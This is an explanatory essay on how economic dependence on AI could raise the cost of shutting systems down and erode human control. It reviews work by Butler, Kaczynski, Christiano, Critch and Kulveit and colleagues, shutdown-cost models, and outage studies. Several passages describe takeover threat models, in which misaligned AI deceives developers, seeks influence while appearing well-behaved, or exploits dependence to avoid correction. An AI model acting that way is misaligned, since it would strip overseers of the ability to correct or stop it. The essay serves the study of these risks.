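# Economic dependence on AI: how people who rely on AI systems could come to protect them, and whether that would cost humanity its control

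## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Economic dependence on AI means that a person, firm or state would suffer a serious loss of income, services or security if AI systems stopped. Some writers on AI risk think this dependence could lead humanity to lose control of its future even if machines never attacked. People would come to rely on AI for things they badly need, and many would then resist attempts to switch it off.

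The simplest case is a hypothetical hospital in *Takeover Not Required*, one of a series of single-author essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI developers to stop before their systems become uncontrollable. The hospital saves a hundred lives a week, brings in AI, and then saves two hundred. It can still switch the AI off, but an administrator who proposes this is now proposing to let a hundred people a week die whom the hospital knows how to save, rather than a return to last year's normal.

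The loss could well be larger, because the comparison assumes that the hospital could still work as well as it did before the AI. Suppose that after some years the staff are out of practice at the work the AI took over, and would save only eighty people a week without it. Switching it off would then mean 120 more deaths a week at first: the hundred people the AI had been saving, and twenty the hospital used to save without help. Retraining the staff might save the twenty, but not the hundred. The *fallback* is the people, skills, equipment and procedures that could do the work if the AI stopped. The *shutdown cost* is the total loss from stopping, including both the benefits lost and the damage done during the change.

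Suppose someone finds evidence that the hospital's AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as the people it serves want. Staff, patients and the town all have reason to ask whether the fault is really that bad, and whether switching the AI off could wait until a replacement is ready.

### The argument in six premises

Stretched from one hospital to a whole economy, the argument runs as follows.

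1. People, firms and states adopt AI because it works better or costs less than what they used before.
2. They come to rely on it, and the fallback decays.
3. The shutdown cost therefore rises.
4. Those who would bear that cost defend the system against attempts to stop or restrict it.
5. When a serious fault appears and the system needs correcting, the correction fails.
6. Humans lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state for good.

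Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and anyone can check them now against adoption figures, tests of skill and records of what happens when a system goes down. Premise 4 is partly empirical. Existing records show whether users, investors and towns already defend AI, but nobody has yet observed them defending it against a well-founded warning of grave harm. Premises 5 and 6 are predictions, for which there are only historical analogies.

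Some links between the premises are stronger than others. Almost by definition, people lose more from a shutdown when their fallback has decayed. It is much less certain that people who stand to lose a lot will defend the system, because they may be too scattered to organise or may decide that the loss is worth accepting. The prospect of a large loss gives them a shared interest in the system, but they must also organise to become a *constituency*, a group whose shared interest leads it to defend the system politically. Correction can fail only if the system has a fault worth correcting, which the other premises don't establish. A town attached to an AI that serves it well has not yet lost anything by its attachment. Even a failed correction is far from a permanent loss of influence, unless the failure lasts or recurs across many institutions.

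Relying on AI, defending it and being controlled by it are separate conditions. A clerk may rely on a program she would be glad to stop using. A mining town may fight for decades to keep its mine open without being governed by it.

Much of the dispute depends on what "could" means. An arrangement is *reversible in practice* if people can undo it and would accept the consequences, which is a stricter test than physical possibility. MIRI illustrates the difference with an example from 1931. When Thomas Edison died, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that the blackout would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. MIRI concedes that a tribute is a weak motive, so the episode is better evidence of how fast opposition forms than of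 what people would do when facing a real threat.

### Butler and Kaczynski

The worry is much older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler set it out in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed under the pseudonym "Cellarius" in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that humans breed by improving them, and expects them to become humanity's successors. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thinks people would probably be better off, since a sensible owner looks after livestock. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and Butler writes that if this is impossible, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done".

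That last step is too quick. Butler goes straight from a shutdown too harmful for anyone to accept to the loss of control, with only a remark about people who are "absolutely acquiescent" in between. But a city cannot do without its waterworks, and that doesn't make its citizens servants of the waterworks. The letter also offers a reassurance, which turns out to matter more than its call to arms. Butler says that machines need people to build, feed and repair them, so the interests of the two are inseparable, at least until machines can reproduce without human help.

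Butler developed these ideas in "The Book of the Machines", a group of chapters in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Some reviewers thought the chapters were meant to mock Darwin, but Butler denied this in a preface.

The modern form of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage by Kaczynski in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He had found it in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but quoted the passage because he saw some merit in its reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

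Kaczynski starts from machines that can do everything better than people can. He expects people to let machines make more decisions because the results are better, while society grows more complex, until the decisions that keep it running are beyond human ability. People would then depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide", even though they had never voluntarily handed over power and the machines had never seized it. This is another way for the fallback to fail. The hospital's staff could relearn the skills they had lost, but retraining would not help with work that had become too difficult for any human.

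The passage describes another possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and has no further use for everyone else. This is *power concentration*, where a small group gains control at the expense of all other people. It is a different danger from all humans losing control together.

In Kaczynski's account, nobody defends the machines, because everyone is equally stuck with them and there is no one to argue with. In reality, shutting AI down would hurt some people badly and others hardly at all. The claim that people who depend on AI would defend it is therefore a claim about conflict between people, and no one made that point in writing for another two decades.

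### Christiano and Critch

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ways humanity could lose control. In the slow one, "going out with a whimper", AI makes it easier to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or lower reported crime, and these drift away from what people care about. Reform movements arise with little sense of direction. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and people may never agree that things have gone wrong. In the fast one, "going out with a bang", some AI systems have learned to seek influence for themselves and behave well only while doing so helps them get it. A war or a cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano saw little protection against this without a large effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines, which "might itself be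 very expensive". He also remarked in passing that many humans would probably sympathise with the AI systems.

In an interview with Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why it would be so hard to take work back from AI. First, if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, there may be nobody comparable to hand the work to, and opting out becomes a hard coordination problem. Second, people may be unsure whether things are going well or badly, and by the time they are sure, the systems that do most of the world's work may be able to stop them from taking it back. Only the first reason would still hold if AI did exactly what its users want.

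Christiano's follow-up, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), is a deliberately pessimistic tale in which automated factories, investment funds and armies advance beyond human understanding. He compares this to riding a train that is already too fast to jump off. People could still shut everything down, but no country could do it alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Meanwhile, people get beautiful new homes and excellent products, and most are happy. Unlike the hospital example, the story shows that what a state loses by shutting down depends on whether its rivals do too, however good its own fallback is.

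Christiano was prompted to post this story by those in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021. Critch (2021) imagines software that automates management. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that can run without outside help. The web sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the web's facilities are too well defended, and too bound up with basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies go on to exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

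Critch tells the story in three versions, varying which jobs are automated first and which institutions keep up, to show that the outcome does not depend on any one actor. Competitive pressure to produce drives events in each version. One version contains the earliest clear statement of premise 4 in this line of writing. Some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so no shutdown occurs. In this version, the people who need AI side with the companies, and they have good reasons to. But the point takes up only half a sentence in a piece of fiction, and Critch does not explain why the dependents would fight or how many of them would.

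### Kulveit and colleagues, and the six claims

The fullest academic treatment came in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a name to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgment. They make six claims:

- Large societal systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
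- Two things keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
- If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of hold on them, and the results may drift away from what people want.
- Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
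- The systems affect one another, so that drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
- If several drift together, humans probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and at the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on labour. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms cater to consumers because consumers have money, and consumers have money mostly because firms need workers. States need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. The best historical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue or similar income and can listen less to citizens it barely taxes. This comparison supports the direction of the effect more than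 its size, because even the harshest oil state has needed human police and soldiers. There is no record of a state that needed almost nobody, as Kulveit and colleagues in effect admit when they say that we have never seen the absence of the hold people have from being needed.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people live on investments, state payments or a basic income, and rapid growth hides the change. They still vote, but politicians use AI to draft laws and even to interpret them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy stops maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Kulveit and colleagues compare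 people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, a much bleaker use of Butler's image.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile written for people choosing careers, calls the problem potentially very important but expresses considerable uncertainty about its likelihood. Its reasons for doubt include the possibility that advanced AI, if it is not scheming against anyone, might help people solve the problem. It also notes that some versions of "disempowerment" could look like a utopia. Interest has spread nonetheless, and in October 2026 CBS News ran a feature on gradual disempowerment whose headline called it possibly the hardest AI doom scenario to stop.

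### Who depends on whom

Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that institutions stop depending on people, while the six-premise argument is about people starting to depend on AI. The two are easy to confuse because the same automation can cause both changes.

In the hospital example, the nurses could strike before the AI arrived, and management had to listen because the hospital could not run without them. Once AI and robots do most of the nursing, a strike would disrupt very little, so the nurses have lost *leverage*, their means of forcing a change. Meanwhile everyone in town, former nurses included, has come to need the AI for medical care. That gives them a *stake* in keeping it on, which makes them want a change less.

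Dependence and loss of leverage can each occur without the other. Modern households depend on the electricity grid, but they keep their leverage because the grid can't run without paying customers and human engineers. Subsistence farmers in an oil state have little leverage because their government has little use for them, but they would still eat if its services stopped.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the obvious remedy for mass unemployment, which is for the state to tax AI and pay people an income. The state would then rely on AI instead of its citizens for revenue, while citizens would rely on the state for money, so economic power would shift from citizens to the state. People living on these payments would have little leverage but a very large stake in keeping the AI running, because switching it off would end their income.

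How much reliance and the loss of leverage each contribute depends on timing. While people still have leverage, they could force a correction, but the losses from a shutdown might deter them. Later, they might badly want a correction and be unable to get one. Reliance alone therefore cannot explain why failed corrections would lead to a permanent loss of influence, and the loss of leverage has to explain much of it. This also implies that support for protecting AI should be strongest during relative disempowerment, when people are comfortable and have most to lose. If their condition slid towards absolute disempowerment, they would have less reason to defend AI, but perhaps too late to matter.

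### How this differs from a sudden takeover

Most writing on AI catastrophe has described a *sudden takeover*, in which a misaligned AI, possibly after a period of deceiving its developers, acts abruptly to gain an advantage that humans cannot overcome. This scenario requires an AI that wants power, or at least behaves as if it did, and that opposes the people who try to stop it. In the dependence argument, the opposition comes instead from patients, pensioners, employers and defence ministries, most of whom have reasonable objections.

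The remedies differ too. If every AI system reliably did what its operators wanted, the danger of a takeover would largely go away, but people would still adopt the systems, come to rely on them, and face a rising cost of shutting them down. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems is not enough, because institutions can drift while every system in them follows its instructions. A remedy would then have to correct that drift or the conduct of whoever gives the instructions.

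MIRI argues that dependence could also help a misaligned AI take over. It reasons that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best system available, and that people connect the best available system to everything useful. The AI would therefore already be running much of the economy when the trouble began. It would not need to seize control of critical systems, because people would have gladly handed them over.

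Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a related point in the comments under Christiano's 2019 post. He thought the half-way conditions in such stories were unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they could no longer undo it, they would keep losing power until they had almost none and AI controlled military force. Christiano agreed that in his story a robot takeover would soon follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the slow phase because he thought it was the last period in which anyone could still have done something. If both are right, comfortable relative disempowerment would not last, and the shutdown cost matters most during what might be a rather short time.

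## How does ordinary use of AI turn into reliance that is costly to end?

People can become dependent on AI without deciding to. A firm hands over one task because the AI does it better or more cheaply, later checks the results less closely, and eventually stops hiring people who could do the task unaided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, calls this process enfeeblement. Each delegation makes sense by itself, but together they can erode the skills and institutions people would need to manage without AI, until going back is practically impossible. Grey and Segerie do not say where that point lies, and people can slow or resist several of the steps towards it.

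### Competition to delegate

Duncan Sabien, who wrote the hospital essay for MIRI in March 2025, also imagines two investment firms that trade on the advice of equally powerful AIs. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the AI to explain its predictions, and examines the code and runs simulations when the explanation is unclear. The other follows the advice blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

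Suppose an AI gives ruinous advice about once in twenty years, and a checking team would catch it. A firm that follows the advice unchecked would still look better than one that checks in the other nineteen years, and investors would probably judge it on those. Competition can therefore reward delegation even when the expected losses exceed the savings. Where errors are frequent and show up quickly, though, the firm that checks should win. Firms can also check only some decisions, such as their largest trades.

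Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people may be outcompeted even by an AI that is no better than they are. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

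Firms may even automate more than is good for their own profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector of identical firms whose workers are also their customers. In its illustrative figures, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so replacing a worker saves 70 cents per dollar of pay. Displaced workers recover only 30% of their income and would have spent half of what they lost on the sector's goods, so the sector loses 35 cents of sales. With ten firms, the one that automates keeps the 70 cents and bears only 3.5 cents of the lost sales. Each firm then automates nearly twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Firms that foresee this still automate, because doing so is profitable whatever the others do.

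In the same model, the pressure is weaker for a monopolist, which would bear all the lost sales itself and so would replace workers only up to the most profitable level. The cost of fitting AI into existing work also limits how many workers every firm replaces. Without that cost, firms in the model would replace their entire workforce.

Some customers also want to deal with people. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Klarna, a payments company that had turned to an AI chatbot for customer service but was recruiting humans for the work again in 2025. Klarna could do so fairly easily because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. And in professions where the law requires a qualified person to sign off the work, a firm cannot leave that person out, even to save time.

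### Why checking gets dropped

Requiring a person to sign off on an AI's work does not guarantee that they check it properly. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that motivating people to oversee AI properly can cost more as the AI becomes more reliable, which the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose carefully checking an AI's work takes a reviewer effort worth $1 and catches nine errors in ten, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the finished work is correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of a correct result by nine percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $11 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, checking raises the chance by only 0.09 points, and the bonus has to be about $1,100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse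 Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

That result depends on how the employer pays, and the same paper also studies better-designed incentives. An employer could, for instance, plant known errors and pay reviewers for finding them. The cost would no longer depend on how often the AI fails.

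Checking also takes time. A team at OpenAI had AI agents write all the code for a product, and the agents produced changes faster than people could review them. The team kept few checks that could delay a change, because waiting slowed the work more than correcting mistakes afterwards. That policy is sensible when mistakes surface quickly and are easy to fix, but not when a fault could stay hidden until it does serious harm.

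Liability could give firms a reason to keep real checks on AI's work. Bauer (2026) observes in *The Institutional Window* that AI makes everyone's finished work look good, so clients can't tell which engineer or radiologist would still catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that has kept its skills will do less damage when the AI fails, so it can afford to promise larger compensation. Clients can infer its skill from that promise.

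Contract law often limits promises to compensate clients for careless delegation. If a client can prove fault only half the time, the promised payment has to be at least twice the loss to cover the loss on average, and courts in Britain or the United States may strike down such a sum as a penalty. Bauer examined five occupations in each country and found that the promise could work in only two of the ten cases, software development and auditing in Britain. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and the figures come from a model with rough inputs rather than from real contracts, but they suggest that liability is an unreliable defence against careless delegation.

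### Systems that assume AI is there

A firm that has only stopped checking AI's work can start again, but going back is harder when a system has been built around AI from the start, because there may be no earlier way of working to return to. For example, OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which people never directly contributed any code, and engineers instead built the tools and structure that let the agents work. An independent commentary, also titled *Harness Engineering*, puts the codebase at over a million lines after five months.

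The hospital's fallback decayed over several years, but OpenAI never had one for this product, because nobody had ever written it by hand. If the agents stopped, there would be no former programmers to call back. The engineers would still know the overall design, and they could give the code to another AI. But it would probably be slow and expensive for them to take over a million lines that none of them had written.

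### Staff and training

The fallback can also shrink before AI is good enough to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train workers for it, and students have less reason to learn it. The money goes into AI instead, which makes the takeover more likely. A hospital that expects AI to read its scans in ten years might train fewer radiologists now. It would then need the AI because it had too few radiologists.

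This can happen even if the forecast is wrong. If the AI then performed worse than expected, the remaining radiologists could command higher pay, which would draw students back into the field. That would correct the mistake, but only after the years it takes to train a doctor.

Beginners are especially at risk of missing out on skills when firms rely on AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that firms are likely to give AI the tasks that junior staff learn from. Senior staff step in only for hard cases and critical failures, so they have less routine work to keep them in practice. In *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models successive cohorts of workers in a firm, AI cuts the wage bill whether or not the firm is still training replacements, so a manager could not tell from the savings alone whether training had stopped.

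*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much work to route through people who are less productive than its AI. Involving them lowers output now but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. Because workers can take this skill to other jobs, part of the benefit goes to them or to their next employer, so the firm may neglect skills it could need in an emergency.

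If workers care little about what a job teaches them, this makes firms invest less. If they care a lot and firms cannot compete on pay, firms in the model can instead invest more, because keeping people involved in the work attracts good workers. This counteracts decay, but unevenly, because it shifts investment towards the more skilled of these workers. A firm concerned only with its fallback would concentrate on the least skilled.

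More reliable AI can make skills harder to maintain. Bauer calculates that, to keep their skills, people must stay actively engaged in 75% of the work in software development, assuming the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, assuming it fails 10% of the time. Few firms would buy an AI and still have people work through 92% of the cases. But Bauer counts only the AI's failures as chances to learn. Simulators, drills and days without AI would also give people practice, so the real requirement is probably much lower.

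Some models predict that skill will collapse suddenly instead of declining steadily. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people delegate more as the AI's lead over them grows, and they forget what they don't practise, which widens the lead further. Average human skill settles above 80% of its maximum when the AI is below 80% of expert level, but falls to about 16% when the AI is at 90%. Recovery is then extremely slow, even if the AI disappears. Making people do a fifth of their tasks unaided preserves 92% more skill than the model's baseline.

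The model's general shape is more believable than its numbers. Studies have found skill loss in doctors and students who used AI, but Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from a single measurement in each of four fields. They also come close to assuming that recovery is impossible, because they give people with no skill only a tiny capacity to learn. Yet medical schools turn novices into doctors every year. They need experienced doctors to teach them, so the danger point may come when the last teachers retire. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar split among individuals. In that model, people who start with enough skill end up independent, and those who start with less end up reliant, even if AI improves their results at first.

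### Complexity and entanglement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, AI safety researcher Hendrycks and technology executives Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the work given to AI would also become more than the people who used to do it could handle. Part of this is what they call *self-reinforcing dependence*, in which operations run by AI set the pace and everyone else needs more AI to keep up. In their account, AI systems start with emails and office tasks, then supervise whole departments, and eventually manage supply chains that no human could.

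They call the next stage *irreversible entanglement*. At this stage, removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk their collapse, and people have lost the skills to take charge again. They compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Armed forces would depend on AI in the same way, as in Christiano's story.

Dependence on AI could plausibly reinforce itself. If a firm's suppliers use AI to revise their prices every minute, human buyers cannot respond in time, and the firm has to automate its buying as well. Retraining people in the old methods would not let the firm go back, because those methods are now too slow for the market. But regulators could slow the market if enough people wanted it, much as stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast.

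"Irreversible" is a stronger claim, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer no evidence for it beyond the comparison with power grids. The situation they describe is *lock-in*, in which leaving an arrangement costs so much that people stay even though they would not choose it again. A locked-in society might still retrain its workers and leave the arrangement some years later. Dependence alone therefore does not meet the stricter test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

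### What a shutdown costs

In the last step, people come to regard the gains from AI as normal. In 2016 Google used AI to cut the energy it needed for cooling its servers by 40%, and MIRI says that an unprecedented gain of this kind becomes the next day's baseline. People would hardly mind a slightly higher electricity bill, but the hospital's baseline is a number of patients saved, so any drop below it counts as harm.

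A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the fallback affects the decision:

shutdown cost = output with AI − output from the fallback + transition losses

A shutdown is worthwhile only if this cost is less than the size of the disaster it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the people deciding assign to that disaster. The probability they assign must therefore exceed the shutdown cost divided by the size of the disaster.

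If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and its staff could still save 100 unaided, a year without AI would mean 100 × 52 = 5,200 more deaths, assuming no transition losses. If the staff's skills had decayed so far that they could save only 60 a week, it would mean 140 × 52 = 7,280 more deaths. Now suppose the AI might cause a disaster that killed a million people. If the staff had kept their skills, a shutdown would be worthwhile if the hospital thought the disaster was more than 0.52% likely. If their skills had decayed, that threshold would be 0.73%.

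Wider adoption has a much larger effect. If many identical hospitals use the same AI and would all have to stop using it at the same time, the strength of belief needed rises in proportion to the number of hospitals.

| Hospitals using the AI | Belief needed if the fallback saves 100 a week | Belief needed if the fallback saves 60 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52% | 0.73% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 52% | 73% |
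| 200 | over 100% | over 100% |

With 200 hospitals, a year's shutdown would kill more people than the disaster, so even certainty would not justify it.

The table holds the disaster at a million deaths, which makes the case for leaving the AI on look stronger than it is. An AI that ran more hospitals could probably do more damage, and if the damage grew in proportion to adoption, the probability of disaster needed to justify a shutdown would not rise. With 200 hospitals using the AI, people would need to think a disaster that killed all eight billion humans only 0.013% likely to justify a shutdown, or 0.018% with the decayed fallback. Even if a shutdown would cause many deaths, it could therefore still be reasonable to switch off a system that might end humanity. To leave it on, people would have to doubt the danger or give more weight to the visible deaths from a shutdown.

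They would have plenty of room for doubt, because nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster to a fraction of a percent, while the hospital could count the extra deaths from a shutdown every week. In the model, this uncertainty favours neither side, because the model uses the average of the possible probabilities. But institutions often require proof or follow the majority, and both habits favour leaving the system on.

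Suppose ten equally credible experts advise the hospital with the decayed fallback. Seven put the probability of disaster at 0.1%, and three put it at 3%. The average is 0.97%, which is above the 0.73% needed, so under the model the hospital should shut the AI down. Yet seven of the ten experts believe that a shutdown would lead to more deaths than it prevented, and a board that followed the majority would leave the AI running. The board might reasonably decide to wait for better evidence. But if the staff kept losing their skills in the meantime, justifying a shutdown would take stronger evidence than it does now.

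### Changing suppliers

These figures apply only if the hospital must give up AI altogether. If only one supplier's system is suspect and a rival's would save 190 patients a week, switching would save 10 fewer patients a week, or 520 a year. A belief of 0.052% is then enough to justify the switch.

Better AI should make it easier to switch suppliers. Firms used to keep outdated software because replacing it meant rebuilding their systems and converting old data by hand, and MIRI acknowledges that AI is getting better at this work. Progress can therefore make a firm less dependent on any one supplier while making it more reliant on AI in general. Easier switching may even speed up adoption, since the fear of being stuck with one supplier is a good reason to hold back.

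Switching to a rival's system doesn't help if that system has the same fault, which is quite possible when companies train their models in similar ways. Switching also helps less if one system is far ahead of the rest, and MIRI points out that each major AI company intends to build the single best one. If the next best system saved only 120 patients a week, switching to it would lead to 4,160 more deaths in a year, not far short of the 5,200 if the hospital went back to its original staff.

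## How much do people and institutions rely on AI now?

Frequent use of AI shows dependence only if people would lose something serious by stopping. A manager who has AI polish every email would be a little slower without it, whereas an engineer who asks it once a month about a system that nobody else understands might be stuck. Most surveys count how many people use AI. To find out what people would lose without it, researchers have studied outages and run experiments that cut off access partway through.

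### Wide use, few hours

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American businesses use AI, according to the latest figures from the Census Bureau's business survey, and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). The share is now above 60% among computing and publishing firms, but growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

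More than half of US employees use AI at work, though many use it only occasionally. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey, found in August 2026 that 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance.

Surveys can give very different estimates of AI use in the same economy. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve (2026) note that compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Part of the gap arises because large firms adopt AI more often, but weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The rest probably comes from differences in who answers the surveys and what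 counts as adoption. For example, a worker who never uses AI still counts towards the 78% if the employer uses it anywhere.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better guide to reliance than any of these figures. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that they used it in only 6.3% of all working hours. Generative AI saved an estimated 2.2% of working hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

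Bick, Blandin and Deming, who made that estimate, ask users in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The answers come close to a direct measure of the loss from a shutdown, and that loss is small. If people judge their own work correctly, the average worker would lose five or six working days a year without generative AI.

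But people may judge wrongly, especially about tasks they no longer practise. The question also leaves out work they would never have attempted without AI, and AI that runs without any employee using it, such as a program that screens payments for fraud. The FRED Blog, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows AI use, hours and time saved all rising steadily.

For now, most work could fall back on people who already do it without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But it found only a small share of specific tasks, under 3%, where at least half of the people doing the task use AI for it. So for nearly every task, most of the people who do it still do it without AI.

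In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May 2026 that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in mental effort.

### When the AI goes down

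AI services fail often enough to give researchers many chances to see how people manage without them. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) collected 5,868 incidents from 2025 and 2026 at 30 providers of AI and computing services. In about 14% of the hours between January 2025 and October 2026, at least one of 17 AI companies had a disruption that affected software developers.

Wu used these outages to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger (blockchain) that records the programs traders release and the trades those programs make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new trading program. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8% to 51% fewer. Releases were low again two days later and then seemed to rebound, leaving the four-day total about 15% below normal.

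Meanwhile, programs that were already running kept exploiting price gaps at 99% of their usual rate. These programs must act within milliseconds, and a language model takes several seconds to answer, so traders evidently use AI to write the programs but not to make the trades. If AI disappeared for good, this market would hardly change on the first day, but the damage would come later, as the programs became outdated and traders took longer to replace them.

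The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu infers reliance from the timing. The inference looks sound, because the same traders kept releasing other kinds of program at about the normal rate during outages, and accounting for failures at cloud computing companies didn't change the result. One kind of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, did fall sharply during outages, and Wu could not determine why. New programs fell by about as much in 2025 as in 2026, so there is no sign that these traders' reliance is growing, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule it out.

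Some workers are hardly affected by an AI outage because they have learned from using the AI. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-support staff who worked with an AI assistant. After several months, the staff kept up their faster pace even when the assistant was down. Their ability to work without it had improved, which is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 2.

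*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that investors trade less when ChatGPT is down. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for companies that had just released news, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest announcements quickly. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that share prices also take longer to absorb information during outages. But the market still worked at about 94% of its usual volume, and investors may have traded later instead.

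Some firms would mainly lose profit if they lost AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds using generative AI earn 3–5% more a year than those that don't, after adjusting for risk, and finds no significant gain for other kinds of investment company. Much of the hedge funds' gain comes from the traders on the other side of their trades. So if every fund lost AI at once, their combined loss would be much smaller than the sum of what each would lose by giving it up alone.

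A longer test came in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT and Italian users lost access for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

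The halving of output is weak evidence of severe dependence, because ChatGPT was only four months old and these programmers had all worked without it the previous autumn. Kreitmeir and Raschky offer a better explanation, which is that Italians spent working time finding ways around the ban. A jump in the use of tools for evading censorship suggests that they were doing so. The recovery is equally hard to interpret, because many of the programmers may have regained access to ChatGPT. The ban shows most clearly that people quickly look for ways to keep a product they like.

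*Beyond Code* (2025) also found a significant fall in productivity among open-source developers during the same ban. The fall could mostly reflect those first few days, or some developers may never have found a good substitute. Their productivity returned to its earlier level once the ban ended.

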